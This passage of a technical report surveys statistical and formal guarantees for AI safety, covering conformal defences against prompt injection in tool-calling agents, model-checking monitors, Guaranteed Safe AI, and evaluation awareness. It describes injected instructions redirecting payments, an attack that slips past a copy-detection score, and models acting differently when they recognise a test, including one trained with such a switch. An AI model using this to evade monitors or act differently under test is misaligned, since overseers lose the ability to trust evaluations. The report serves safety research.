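Free text has no short list of possible labels, so researchers had to adapt the method. Quach and colleagues (2023) introduced conformal language modelling, which builds sets of sampled answers. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) surveys this approach and several others. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) introduced conformal factuality, in which software splits an answer into separate claims, scores each for its risk of being wrong and deletes those that score above a threshold. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) builds on that procedure. Here too the guarantee can hold when the output is useless, because an answer with every claim deleted contains no errors.

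*C-SafeGen* (2026) applies the same idea to harmful output. It can bound the risk for a given configuration of its safeguards, or identify the configurations that achieve a desired level of risk.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that call tools, such as a function that sends an email or makes a payment. In an attack called prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or message that the agent reads, and can thereby redirect a payment to another account. Each call has several fields, which carry different risks. For example, outside text may reasonably influence the body of an email, but it should never determine the recipient.

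The method scores each field by how much more closely it resembles the untrusted text than the user's request, and allows the field if the score is below a threshold. Each role that a field can play, such as target (where the action goes), credential or content, has its own threshold. A violation is a field that the attacker has changed and the system allows. Each role's threshold is the highest one at which (v + 1)/(n + 1) stays within that role's budget, where v is the number of violations among n calibration fields.

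The separate thresholds matter because target fields make up only about 12 per cent of all fields. A budget of 1 per cent across all fields therefore permits violations in about 8 per cent of target fields. In one test with an overall budget of 10 per cent, only 2.9 per cent of all fields were violations, yet the system let through every target field that the attacker had changed.

Rahman and colleagues compared defences on recorded runs of six language models from two benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. The attack column gives the share of attacked runs in which a high-risk field got through:

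| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed if flagged calls are rejected | Tasks completed if flagged fields revert to trusted values | Harmless fields blocked or changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 35.1% | 35.1% | 0% |
| One conformal threshold for all fields | 6.0% | 27.4% | 35.0% | 16.4% |
| Fixed threshold per argument, not conformal | 2.1% | 27.2% | 32.3% | 6.6% |
| Conformal threshold per role | 0.0% | 9.9% | 25.2% | 30.6% |

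The separate thresholds stopped every attack in this comparison, but rejecting flagged calls outright cut the number of tasks the agents completed to less than a third of the number with no defence. These figures come from replaying recorded runs, so they do not show how an agent would respond to a blocked call.

Some roles were too rare for the researchers to certify separately. The models produced only about 91 credential fields, but a bound of 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence requires about 300, even with no failures. The researchers therefore pooled credentials with other high-risk roles, so the certificate covers the pool as a whole but not credentials on their own. Several fields can also come from the same run and tend to be alike, which makes the sample less informative than its size suggests.

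The guarantee applies to individual fields rather than whole tasks. If an agent fills in 50 target fields during a task, a violation rate of 1 per cent per field would allow a violation in up to half of its tasks.

### What an average can hide

Coverage of 99 per cent, like a bound on the failure probability, is an average over requests. A system can achieve it and still be wrong on every request in one language, or every question about one dangerous chemical, if those make up no more than 1 per cent of the total. Statisticians call this average guarantee marginal coverage, and they call a guarantee that holds for each input conditional coverage.

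The share of attacks in the data creates a similar problem. In the benchmarks that Rahman and colleagues used, 85 to 94 per cent of the target fields were under attack. If only 1 per cent are under attack in real use, a system could let every attack through and still meet a violation budget of 1 per cent. Calibrating on attacked fields alone solves this, because it bounds the share of attacks that succeed however common attacks are. Likewise, if the chatbot's developer wants to miss at most 1 per cent of dangerous requests, they have to choose the threshold for "dangerous" using only examples that people have labelled dangerous.

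Calibrating separately works for any group the developer can name in advance, but each group needs its own examples, at least 99 for a miss rate of 1 per cent. If a group makes up 1 per cent of requests, the developer would need a random sample of about 9,900 requests to get that many.

Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that, when inputs vary continuously, no method can extend this guarantee to every individual input without assumptions about the data and still give intervals of finite expected length. Suppose a method predicts a number, such as a patient's change in blood pressure, by giving an interval, and that for every distribution and every input x the interval contains the true number with probability at least 0.95. Now suppose the true number is always y within a tiny region around x. If the region is small enough, the calibration data will almost certainly contain no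 example from it, so the method cannot detect this. Yet its interval must contain y with probability of about 0.95. Since y could be any number, the interval must contain each number with about that probability, which makes its expected length infinite.

By the same reasoning, each of the chatbot's three labels would have to be on the list about 95 per cent of the time at almost every input, so the chatbot would abstain on nearly every request.

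Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, asked whether it would help to weaken the requirement to coverage within every group that makes up at least a fraction g of the population, including groups nobody had thought of beforehand. A crude way to achieve this is to keep the overall miss rate at or below α·g. Even if all the misses fall in one group of size g, that group's miss rate is then at most α. For 95 per cent coverage in every group that makes up a tenth of patients, the doctor needs 99.5 per cent coverage overall, which requires much wider intervals. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better.

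The crude method needs a lot of calibration data to support a safety claim. To miss at most 1 per cent of cases in every group that makes up a thousandth of requests, it must have an overall miss rate of at most one in 100,000, which takes at least 99,999 calibration examples. Methods that protect only a limited family of groups, such as groups of similar patients, can do better, but someone has to choose how to measure similarity.

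### When the data change

Exchangeability fails if the calibration examples differ systematically from later cases. This can happen because people use the system in new ways, attackers adapt to it, or it behaves differently when it recognises a test. Several remedies avoid assuming exchangeability, but each requires some other knowledge of how the data arise.

If the developer knows exactly how the mix of inputs has changed, reweighting the calibration examples restores the guarantee. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), by Tibshirani and colleagues, introduced this method, which weights each example by the ratio of its input's probability in deployment to its probability in calibration. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of software that reads medical scans, calibrated on equal numbers of infants and adults although only 5 per cent of the hospital's patients are infants.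 Each infant's score gets a weight of 5/50, or 0.1, and each adult's a weight of 95/50, or 1.9, and the developer sets the threshold from the weighted scores.

The method assumes that only the mix of inputs has changed, and that a given scan still has the same chance of showing disease. The developer must also know the ratios, or estimate them well. That is feasible for patients' ages, but nobody can write down the probability of a particular paragraph of text among this month's requests. Large ratios also require more calibration data. If a request is a hundred times more likely in deployment than in calibration, its threshold at α = 0.001 is finite only with about 100,000 calibration examples. If the request could never have appeared in the calibration data, the threshold is infinite however many examples there are.

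A developer who does not know the ratios may still be able to put an upper limit on the overall change. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcomes in common. Therefore, if the probability that the score exceeds the threshold is at most α in calibration, it is at most α plus the total variation distance in deployment. A change in 1 per cent of requests can produce a distance of 0.01. With α = 0.001, that distance raises the bound on the miss rate to 0.011, eleven times the original.

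Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, extended this to data that drift, where each calibration example may come from a different distribution. If the examples are independent, d_i is the distance between example i's distribution and that of the new case, and w_i is a weight between 0 and 1 chosen in advance, then coverage falls by at most

2(w_1·d_1 + … + w_n·d_n)/(1 + w_1 + … + w_n)

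Giving old examples less weight therefore limits the loss of coverage if the oldest data differ most. On Australian electricity-use data, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90 per cent target for a long period, while that of the weighted version stayed close to it. But the distances are never known exactly, and Barber and colleagues acknowledge that the result is meaningless if the bound is very large.

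Giving older data less weight also limits how small α can be. If each example counts 1 per cent less than the one after it, the weights of all past examples add up to at most 99, however many there are. The new case has a weight of 1, so the method behaves as if it had at most 99 examples and cannot support a miss rate below 1 per cent. For a rate of 0.001, the weights can shrink by at most 0.1 per cent per example, so the method adapts to change about ten times more slowly.

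Total variation can overstate the loss of coverage because it takes in every possible event, whereas coverage depends only on whether a score lies above or below a threshold. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest difference between the shares of the two distributions that lie below any one value. In one of its examples, the total variation bound allows coverage to fall by 200 per cent, and so guarantees nothing, while the new bound supports an interval whose coverage approaches 90 per cent as the data grow. Using either distance still requires some knowledge of deployment. A developer with enough labelled examples from deployment to estimate how far the scores have shifted could instead recalibrate on them.

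Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a method that needs no limit on the change, in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). It corrects the threshold after each case, in the way that a thermostat corrects the temperature. If α_t is the miss rate used to set the threshold at step t, and e_t is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, then

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − e_t)

where γ is the size of the correction. A miss makes the system more cautious, and a success makes it slightly less so. Once α_t falls below 0, the list contains every label and misses stop. Once it rises above 1, the list is empty and every case is a miss. So α_t can never stray far outside the range from 0 to 1. Adding up the corrections over T steps shows that the average miss rate differs from α by at most (1 + γ)/(γT), whatever the data do, even if an opponent chooses them.

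This guarantee is weaker, as *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out, because it holds only on average over the stream of data. With γ = 0.01, it takes about 100,000 steps to bring the average within 0.001 of the target. A system that ignored its inputs, listing every label for nine requests and no label for the tenth, would also achieve 90 per cent coverage in the long run. The method also needs feedback after each case on whether it was right, and it becomes more cautious only after a miss. That may be acceptable for forecasts of electricity demand, where errors are frequent and have minor consequences, but it offers little protection against a failure that must not happen even once.

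If an attacker can alter inputs, the developer can calibrate on worst cases by using, for each example, the highest loss that any permitted alteration could cause, such as replacing up to three words. If each possible loss falls as the system becomes more cautious, so does the highest of them. Conformal risk control therefore still applies, and Angelopoulos and colleagues include this adversarial version among their extensions. Finding the highest loss for a neural network is the kind of search that Sälzer and Lange proved NP-complete, although randomised smoothing, which averages a model's answers over many random alterations, can sometimes provide an upper limit. The guarantee covers only the alterations on the developer's list.

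Rahman and colleagues also tested a new kind of attack. Their score works largely by detecting text that the agent has copied from an untrusted source, but in these attacks the attacker's exact text no longer appeared in that source. A fixed threshold chosen for the earlier attacks let through 4.8 per cent of target fields on average and 60 per cent in the worst case. Recalibrating their own method reduced violations to 0.04 per cent, but this required people to label examples of the new attack first. Because the score no longer distinguished the attacker's text from the user's, the recalibrated system reached this low rate by blocking or changing 84 per cent of the harmless fields.

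## Probabilistic model checking and the model it depends on

Probabilistic model checking calculates a system's probability of failure from a mathematical model of how the system moves from one situation to the next, whereas random testing and conformal prediction use only samples of the system's behaviour. The calculation can be exact and can cover runs of unlimited length, which no set of tests can do. But the result applies to the real system only as far as the model is right.

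### States, transitions and equations

The simplest such model is a Markov chain. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) gives the standard definition: a finite set of states, a starting state, a table of the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and labels that mark which facts hold in each state. The next state depends only on the current one, an assumption known as the Markov property. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a state for a language-model agent can record the progress of the task, the agent's memory and its past tool calls, with labels such as "authenticated" or "budget exceeded".

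The developer writes the safety property in a formal language, usually probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). The formula

P≤ε [ F unsafe ]

means that the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most ε. Writing F≤200 instead of F limits the claim to 200 steps. A program such as PRISM takes the chain and the formula, and reports whether the formula holds or what the probability is.

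Suppose that the coding agent has four states. It starts in "working", and a run ends when it reaches "done" or "failure":

| From | To done | To working | To error | To failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.10 | 0.889 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Error | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |

Let w be the probability of eventual failure from "working" and e the same from "error". Each equals the average of the probabilities one step later:

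w = 0.889w + 0.010e + 0.001

e = 0.9w + 0.1

Substituting the second equation into the first gives 0.102w = 0.002, so w is about 0.0196. The agent fails in about 2.0 per cent of runs, and once it has made an error, its risk of failing is about 11.8 per cent.

A chain with a million states gives a million equations, and for large chains software often uses value iteration instead of solving them directly. This method sets the failure probability to 1 for "failure" and 0 for every other state, then repeatedly recalculates each state's value from those of the states it can move to. After n rounds, the value for "working" is exactly the probability of failing within n steps. In the example it is 0.1 per cent after one round, 0.29 after two, 1.25 after ten and 1.95 after fifty. The limit is p_∞, the probability of ever failing. No general method can bound p_∞ usefully for arbitrary programs, but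 it can be computed here because a small table describes the whole system.

Value iteration approaches the true probability from below, so stopping early gives an estimate that is too low. If the only way out of a state is a one-in-a-billion chance of failure, each round raises the estimate by about a billionth, which looks like convergence even though the true probability of eventual failure is 1. Model checkers that guard against this error run a second iteration that approaches from above, and stop when the two estimates nearly meet.

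A Markov decision process adds choices. Each state offers one or more actions, and each action has its own transition probabilities. Suppose that after an error the agent can choose between a careful repair, which leads to failure with probability 0.1, and a quick one, which does so with probability 0.2. The checker replaces the equation for e with

e = max(0.9w + 0.1, 0.8w + 0.2)

and finds the highest failure probability that any way of choosing can produce, which is 2.9 per cent. Taking the minimum instead gives the lowest, 2.0 per cent.

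The higher figure holds however the agent chooses, even if its choices depend on everything that has happened so far. A developer can therefore assume that the language model may pick any available action, and needs probabilities only for the actions' effects. The resulting figure is often too pessimistic to use. If one of the available actions deletes the user's files, the calculation has to cover the case where the agent picks it, so the highest failure probability is 1.

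The answer depends heavily on the numbers in the table. A developer who believes that one error in ten leads to failure, when the truth is one in five, will report 2.0 per cent for an agent that fails 2.9 per cent of the time. A mistake a hundred times smaller elsewhere in the table has the same effect. If the chance of failing directly from "working" is 0.002 instead of 0.001, the answer is again 2.9 per cent, because the agent spends about ten steps in that state and runs the risk at each one. The software solves the equations correctly in every case and gives no warning that a number is wrong.

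When a language model generates text, the transition probabilities are known exactly, because the state is the text so far and the model computes the probability of every possible next token. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* applies model checking to this process. This is difficult because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 texts of ten tokens. A checker can work "on the fly", without first building the whole chain, but it can visit only a tiny share of those texts. To give a valid upper bound on the probability of failure, it has to count every text it skipped as a failure.

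### Simulating instead of solving

If a model is too large to solve, software can simulate it many times and count the failures. Engineers call this statistical model checking, and the number of runs it needs does not depend on the number of states. By Hoeffding's inequality, which Masashi Okamoto had proved for yes-or-no outcomes in 1958, the estimate is within t of the true probability with confidence 1 − δ if

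n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2t²)

This gives 18,445 runs for a precision of ±0.01 at 95 per cent confidence, and about 1.84 million for ±0.001. A precision of ±0.01 is poor for the coding agent, because it only places the failure probability between about 1 and 3 per cent. A Clopper–Pearson interval from the same 18,445 runs would narrow that to roughly 1.8 to 2.2 per cent.

Often the tester only needs to know whether the failure probability p is acceptable, and then a test that Abraham Wald devised in 1943 usually needs far fewer runs. Suppose that 2 per cent is acceptable and 4 per cent is not. After each run, the tester divides the probability of the results so far if p were 4 per cent by their probability if p were 2 per cent. Each failure doubles this ratio, and each clean run multiplies it by 0.96/0.98. The tester accepts the system if the ratio falls to 1/20 and rejects it if the ratio reaches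 20. Starting from the first run, the tester would accept after 146 clean runs in a row or reject after five failures in a row.

Extending a zero-failure test after a failure makes a false pass more likely. Wald's test allows a decision after every run because its stopping rule accounts for this risk. Every series of results that leads to acceptance is at least 20 times as likely when the failure rate p is 2 per cent as when it is 4 per cent. Adding up the probabilities of all such series shows that the chance of accepting a system that fails 4 per cent of the time is at most one in twenty. The test takes fewer than 450 runs on average if p is 2 or 4 per cent, compared with about 780 for a fixed-length test with the same error rates. If p lies in between, the test tends to take longer and may accept or reject the system.

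In a decision process, a simulator must pick an action wherever the model allows more than one, so simulation cannot find the worst case without a search over policies for choosing actions. Simulating a model takes little compute, but errors in the model carry over to the results. Running the real system avoids those errors, and statistical model checking is then random testing with the property stated in a formal language.

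### Where undecidability returns

The equations for a decision process assume that whoever chooses the actions can see the current state. In a partially observable Markov decision process, the decision-maker gets only clues about the state, as a doctor sees symptoms and not the disease. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 2003 that no algorithm can decide, for every such model, whether some plan reaches a goal with probability above a given threshold when there is no time limit. The "goal" can be an unsafe state, so no algorithm can decide in general whether some plan would make failure more likely than ε.

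This is true even if the decision-maker sees nothing and has to fix the sequence of actions in advance. The problem is then equivalent to the emptiness problem for probabilistic automata, which are finite machines that read a string of symbols and change state at random after each one. The emptiness problem is the problem of deciding whether such a machine accepts any string with probability above a given threshold, and Azaria Paz proved in 1971 that it is undecidable. No algorithm can even distinguish, in every case, a machine that accepts some string with probability above 0.99 from one that accepts no string with probability above 0.01. Although the machine has finitely many states, the probabilities of being in each of them can take infinitely many values, and those values can serve as a Turing machine's unlimited memory.

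The undecidable question concerns all strategies. Fixing a single strategy with finite memory turns the model into an ordinary Markov chain, which a checker can solve. A time limit also makes the problem decidable, because only finitely many strategies differ within a fixed number of steps, although there are usually too many to try.

Programs with unlimited memory are also difficult to check. A probabilistic program is an ordinary program that can also toss coins, and it terminates almost surely if it stops with probability 1. For example, a program might set a counter to 1, add or subtract 1 after each toss, and stop when the counter reaches 0. It stops with probability 1 if the coin is fair, but with probability 49/51, or about 96 per cent, if the coin favours adding by 51 to 49. Benjamin Kaminski and Joost-Pieter Katoen proved in 2015 that deciding almost-sure termination, even for one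 given input, is as hard as deciding whether an ordinary program halts on every input, which is harder than the halting problem. To check an agent that can store unlimited notes, someone therefore has to replace its memory with a finite summary and decide what to leave out.

### Learning a chain from an agent's runs

Researchers estimate the transition probabilities of a language-model agent from recorded runs, because nobody can derive them from first principles. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) does this for a simulated household agent driven by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. One of its example rules is that the agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. It reduces each situation to a few true-or-false facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen, and treats each combination of facts as a state.

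They then counted transitions. In the stove example, 31 of 184 recorded steps from "stove off, in the kitchen" led to the state with the stove on, which gives a probability of about 0.17. They added one to the count of every transition that was physically possible, so that an event would not get a probability of zero merely because the recordings lacked it. While the agent works, a monitor uses PRISM's results to find the probability that it will stay safe from its current state. If that falls below a threshold, the monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to its instructions so that it can change its plan:

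| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Warns below 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Stops below 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stops below 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |

Stopping the agent below 0.9 prevented nearly all the unsafe runs, but it left nine in ten tasks unfinished. Warnings gave a better balance, with fewer unsafe runs and more completed tasks than stopping it below 0.5.

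Wang and colleagues also applied the method to Apollo, a self-driving system that does not use a language model. At a threshold of 0.7, the monitor warned of a collision up to 38.66 seconds ahead, but it also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. At 0.3, it raised no false alarms, and the warnings in seven scenarios came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes ProbGuard as using PAC ("probably approximately correct") bounds, which here mean that, with high confidence, the learned chain's answer is close to the true one. The experiments did not meet those bounds. Each chain was learned from 30 runs, but Wang and colleagues calculated that the household agent would need between 530 and 100,000 runs to get within 0.1 of the truth with 95 per cent confidence. For driving, they accepted a weaker guarantee that needs 185 to 1,016 runs. They acknowledged that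 they were testing whether the monitor is useful, not certifying the chains.

Okamoto's formula also gives 185, the lowest of those figures, for the same precision without any chain. This match is expected if every recorded run starts in the same state and ends in success or failure, and the developer only counts transitions. The agent then leaves each intermediate state exactly as often as it enters it, so solving the equations reproduces the recorded totals. The chain's failure probability therefore equals the share of recorded runs that failed, and fitting the chain does not improve that estimate.

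A chain is useful for estimating the risk in the middle of a run, or after a change to one part of the system. Those estimates depend on the Markov property. Suppose half of the coding agent's errors involve locked files, where one attempted repair in five leads to failure, and the other half are typing mistakes, which never lead directly to failure. The average probability that a repair leads to failure is still 0.1, so the chain gives a risk of about 12 per cent after any error. The true risk is about 22 per cent after a locked-file error and 2 per cent after a typing mistake.

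Wang and colleagues name the Markov assumption as a primary threat to their results, and note that PAC bounds do not cover a poor choice of states. The monitor's warnings also make the agent behave differently from how it did in the recordings, and the monitor does not update its Markov chain to reflect the change.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes building quantitative guarantees for advanced AI from models of this general kind. It argues that tests alone are not enough. ChatGPT, for example, was evaluated for months, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

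Dalrymple and colleagues propose three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces checkable evidence that the system meets the specification in the world model. In the coding example, these are the Markov chain, the PCTL formula and PRISM. But they want a world model that covers every future effect relevant to the specification. The verifier may supply a proof, an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a bound that converges as computing power grows.

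All these guarantees are relative to the world model, so it matters how far its errors can carry. Suppose that the verifier proves a failure probability of at most ε over T steps, and that at every step the model's probabilities differ from the real ones by a total variation distance of at most η. The errors can add up from step to step:

real failure probability ≤ ε + Tη

If ε is one in a million, T is 200 and η is 0.0001, the bound for the real system is just over 2 per cent. The bound would stay below two in a million only if η were less than five in a billion. Confirming a value that small by observation would be about as hard as confirming an aircraft failure rate of one per billion hours.

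Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want the world model to err on the side of caution, which they call conservative overapproximation. One way is to give each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single number, and have the verifier use the worst case. If the coding agent's chance of failure after an error lies anywhere between 0.05 and 0.2, the bound is 2.9 per cent, and it holds for every value in the range. The modeller no longer needs the exact probability, but still has to know that it lies inside the range. A range wide enough to be certain of containing it may give a bound too close to 1 to be useful.

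### A Bayesian bound on harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies how a system could derive a cautious world model from data. The method considers a set of theories of the world, one of which is correct, without knowing which one. If the chance of harm from an action is below 1 per cent under the most pessimistic theory, it is also below 1 per cent under the correct one. Including every conceivable theory would block every action, so the method includes only theories that the data leave plausible.

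It measures plausibility by the posterior, which is a theory's prior probability multiplied by the probability it gave the data, rescaled so that all the posteriors add up to 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior, however much data arrive and even if the observations depend on one another. The proof shows that 1 divided by this posterior does not rise on average, so it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, just as a gambler without an edge has at most a 1 in 20 chance of turning £1 into £20.

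The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one that holds at least a share α of the combined posterior of itself and all those ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always among those kept. In that case,

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory kept

For independent observations, Bengio and colleagues also proved a version that does not need α. It uses the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. The bound holds once there are enough observations, but the theorem does not specify how many.

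The first bound becomes very cautious if the true theory has a small prior. With a prior of 1 in 1,000 and δ = 0.05, α must be below 1 in 20,000, so a theory with a posterior probability of only about 1 in 20,000 can block an action. If the true theory takes 100 bits to describe and has a prior of 2^−100, α must be below about 4 × 10^−32, and almost any theory could block an action. If the true theory is not on the list, the guarantee does not apply.

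Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a game in which an agent chooses between ten slot-machine arms. A hidden pattern, one of 1,024, determines how much each arm pays on average. A payout above a certain limit makes the machine explode and ends the game, so pursuing high payouts conflicts with safety. Over 10,000 games of up to 25 steps, a guardrail with α near 0 blocked almost every action, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little. With α near 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values did about as well as averaging over the theories, which comes with no guarantee.

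For comparison, one guardrail was given the hidden pattern. Even this guardrail let the agent die often if it allowed actions with up to a 10 per cent chance of harm, because 25 actions at 10 per cent each give a 93 per cent chance of at least one explosion.

One attraction of the method is that it can block tampering with the data. Data show whether somebody recorded harm, which may differ from whether harm occurred. The theories "harm occurred" and "harm was recorded" make the same predictions until somebody interferes with the records, so the method is likely to keep both if α is small enough. If the "harm occurred" theory counts interference as harm, the guardrail can block even the first attempt to interfere. But Bengio and colleagues leave open how to compute the posteriors for realistic theories. A neural network could approximate them, but it would make mistakes, and an agent might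 learn to find the actions whose risk the network underestimates.

### Dickson's objections and the replies

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post by one of the framework's authors, calls it one of the two most substantive critiques. Engineers used formal verification on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but the guarantee covered only bugs in the code, not whether the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about a fifth of the risk to software.

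Dickson considered the most serious threats from AI even harder to model. Whether a new virus is dangerous depends on what it does in a human body, which has some 36 trillion cells. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell. Simulating a person would also require detailed initial measurements of that person. Even if a proof about a DNA synthesiser were correct, the owner would still have to check that the physical machine matches the one in the proof.

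Agustín Martinez Suñe, a verification researcher now at the British research agency ARIA, replied that the approach does not rely on a failure rate of zero and that the specification can include a probability of harm. His reply matches the definition in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, but it does not answer the objection about modelling, because a bound of 1 per cent still requires showing that the model's errors are smaller than that.

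Other defenders replied that the useful questions are often narrower than Dickson's examples. To show that a synthesiser cannot make any pathogen on a list, an engineer needs a model of the machine and the list, but not of the human body. Like CSER, they pointed out that nobody has to verify arbitrary machines, and they added that engineers already have good formal models of circuits, fluids and materials. These replies work for a lock, a synthesiser with a fixed blacklist or the controller of a power station, but they do not cover a pathogen missing from the list.

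Harm that works through people's decisions is even harder to model. In the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a critic asked how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, which a guarantee against manipulation would need. The framework's supporters have no worked example. A model broad enough to include every way a person might react to a message would include harmful reactions to almost any message, so the verifier would reject nearly everything.

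A commenter in the same discussion called it "risible" to claim that useful overapproximations are feasible, and added that monitoring a system in use would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. The first claim is too sweeping, given the narrower cases. As for the second, monitoring is still needed because the guarantee holds only while the world behaves as the model allows, so somebody has to watch for observations that the model rules out.

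### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Since 2024, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been running a £59 million programme to put the approach into practice, with Dalrymple as the programme's first director. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies what the AI does.

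The programme has since changed course twice. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that it had cancelled a competition to fund a team that would develop specialised AI for the purpose, because he now expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. Nora Ammann is now the director, and Dalrymple is a technical adviser. In the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann reports that £18 million moved from that work to open-source tools for writing and checking mathematical models and proofs. She also concedes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

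The second change is that ARIA dropped a planned call for projects on physical systems, although existing ones will run to completion, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. ARIA said that AI had advanced faster than expected and that it could no longer assume high-risk models would not be openly released. It is instead putting £22 million into eight projects that test whether AI can help prove the security of software and hardware in real use, and a further call is open.

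Cybersecurity suits formal proof because the modelling problem is much smaller there. A program's text almost completely describes what it will do, apart from faults in the compiler and the hardware. Ammann also notes that formally verified components held up under sustained attack by testers in an earlier American programme, including on a crewed helicopter. The thesis still lists power grids and clinical trials among its aims, along with probabilistic specifications such as an upper bound on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. But the current programme is due to end in late 2027, and its newest projects test whether AI can help prove things about code, not whether anyone can bound the harm an advanced AI system might do in the physical world.

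## Systems that can tell tests from real use

Nobody has a mathematical model of the world good enough to bound what a general-purpose agent will do in it, so claims about such agents rest mainly on tests. Suppose the coding agent completes ten thousand independent, correctly graded test runs without deleting a file outside its working folder. With 95 per cent confidence, its failure probability on the test distribution is at most 0.0003. But suppose the testers set up every project a few minutes before the run, whereas real projects have years of history, and the agent deletes the wrong files only in old projects. Then the agent may fail in nearly every real project, even though the bound is true for the test distribution.

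Evaluation awareness is a system's ability to tell, better than chance, whether a run is a test. Any difference between test inputs and real ones weakens a bound, though failures are usually unrelated to that difference. But if a system behaves differently when it recognises a test, nearly all its failures can occur in real use that doesn't resemble the tests. This can happen without any intent to deceive. An agent that learned careful habits in tidy practice projects and careless ones elsewhere could produce the same test results as an agent that was hiding something.

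### Santos-Grueiro's theorem

In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) asks whether test results can show which of several possible systems is being tested. A test procedure can produce only a finite set of histories, which are records of the system's inputs and actions. An alignment hypothesis specifies how the system would act in every history, including those that no test produces. The system may pick up a signal from its surroundings, such as a phrase in its instructions, that is more or less common in tests than in real use. Santos-Grueiro calls a system evaluation-aware if its actions depend on such a signal, which is a stronger condition than being able to recognise a test.

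The theorem assumes that the tester sees behaviour only in the test histories, that the possible systems include some whose actions depend on Z, and that two of the possible systems act identically in every test history but differently elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no test of this kind can tell those two apart. In every test history, each action has the same probability under both systems, so each possible set of test results does too. Repeating the tests any number of times therefore cannot favour one system over the other.

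Assuming that such a pair exists is very close to assuming the conclusion, and the proof does not need the assumption about Z. Agarwal's trilemma relied on a similar pair. Here too, random inputs from real use would expose any difference that is not too rare, so the theorem matters when testers cannot draw such inputs. In that case, evaluation awareness makes the pair plausible, because a single detectable cue can separate all the tests from much of real use. Santos-Grueiro presents the result as conditional and says that testing remains essential.

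A simulation in the same paper shows how large the difference can be. An agent must cross a 10-by-10 grid without stepping in lava. Blue guardrails always mark the bridge in the test layouts but appear in only half of the real ones. One agent avoids lava everywhere, while another takes a safe path if it detects guardrails and a risky short cut otherwise. In 100,000 test episodes each, the careful agent failed 0.009 per cent of the time and the switching agent 0.008 per cent. In the real layouts, the careful agent failed 0.024 per cent of the time and the switching agent 48.4 per cent.

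Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to give one label when its instructions stated that it was under evaluation and another when they stated that it was in deployment. It gave the right label for every new prompt when the instructions kept their original wording. When the instructions were reworded, it gave the right label in only 15.9 per cent of 2,880 cases and neither label in two thirds.

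The experiment shows that ordinary training can put this kind of switch into a language model. But the switch was fragile, and a tester who varied the wording would have noticed something odd. The labels were also harmless symbols, so the result doesn't show how often training produces a dangerous switch by accident.

### How far recognition stretches a bound

The theorem does not limit how far real behaviour can depart from test results. Santos-Grueiro shows that the total variation distance between the system's behaviour in tests and in real use is at most √(2I), where I measures how much the signal reveals about whether a run is a test. For this bound to be below 0.001, I must be less than a millionth of the information needed to identify a test with certainty, which no tester could realistically show. But the bound does not use the test results, and a tighter limit on failures in real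 use is possible when a system almost never fails in tests.

The following calculation, which is original to this report, assumes that a system fails only on a chosen set of inputs, and that tests have shown this set to have a probability of at most ε under the test distribution. The worst case for real use is found by ranking inputs by the ratio of their probability in real use to their probability in tests, then adding them to the set from the highest ratio down until the set's test probability reaches ε.

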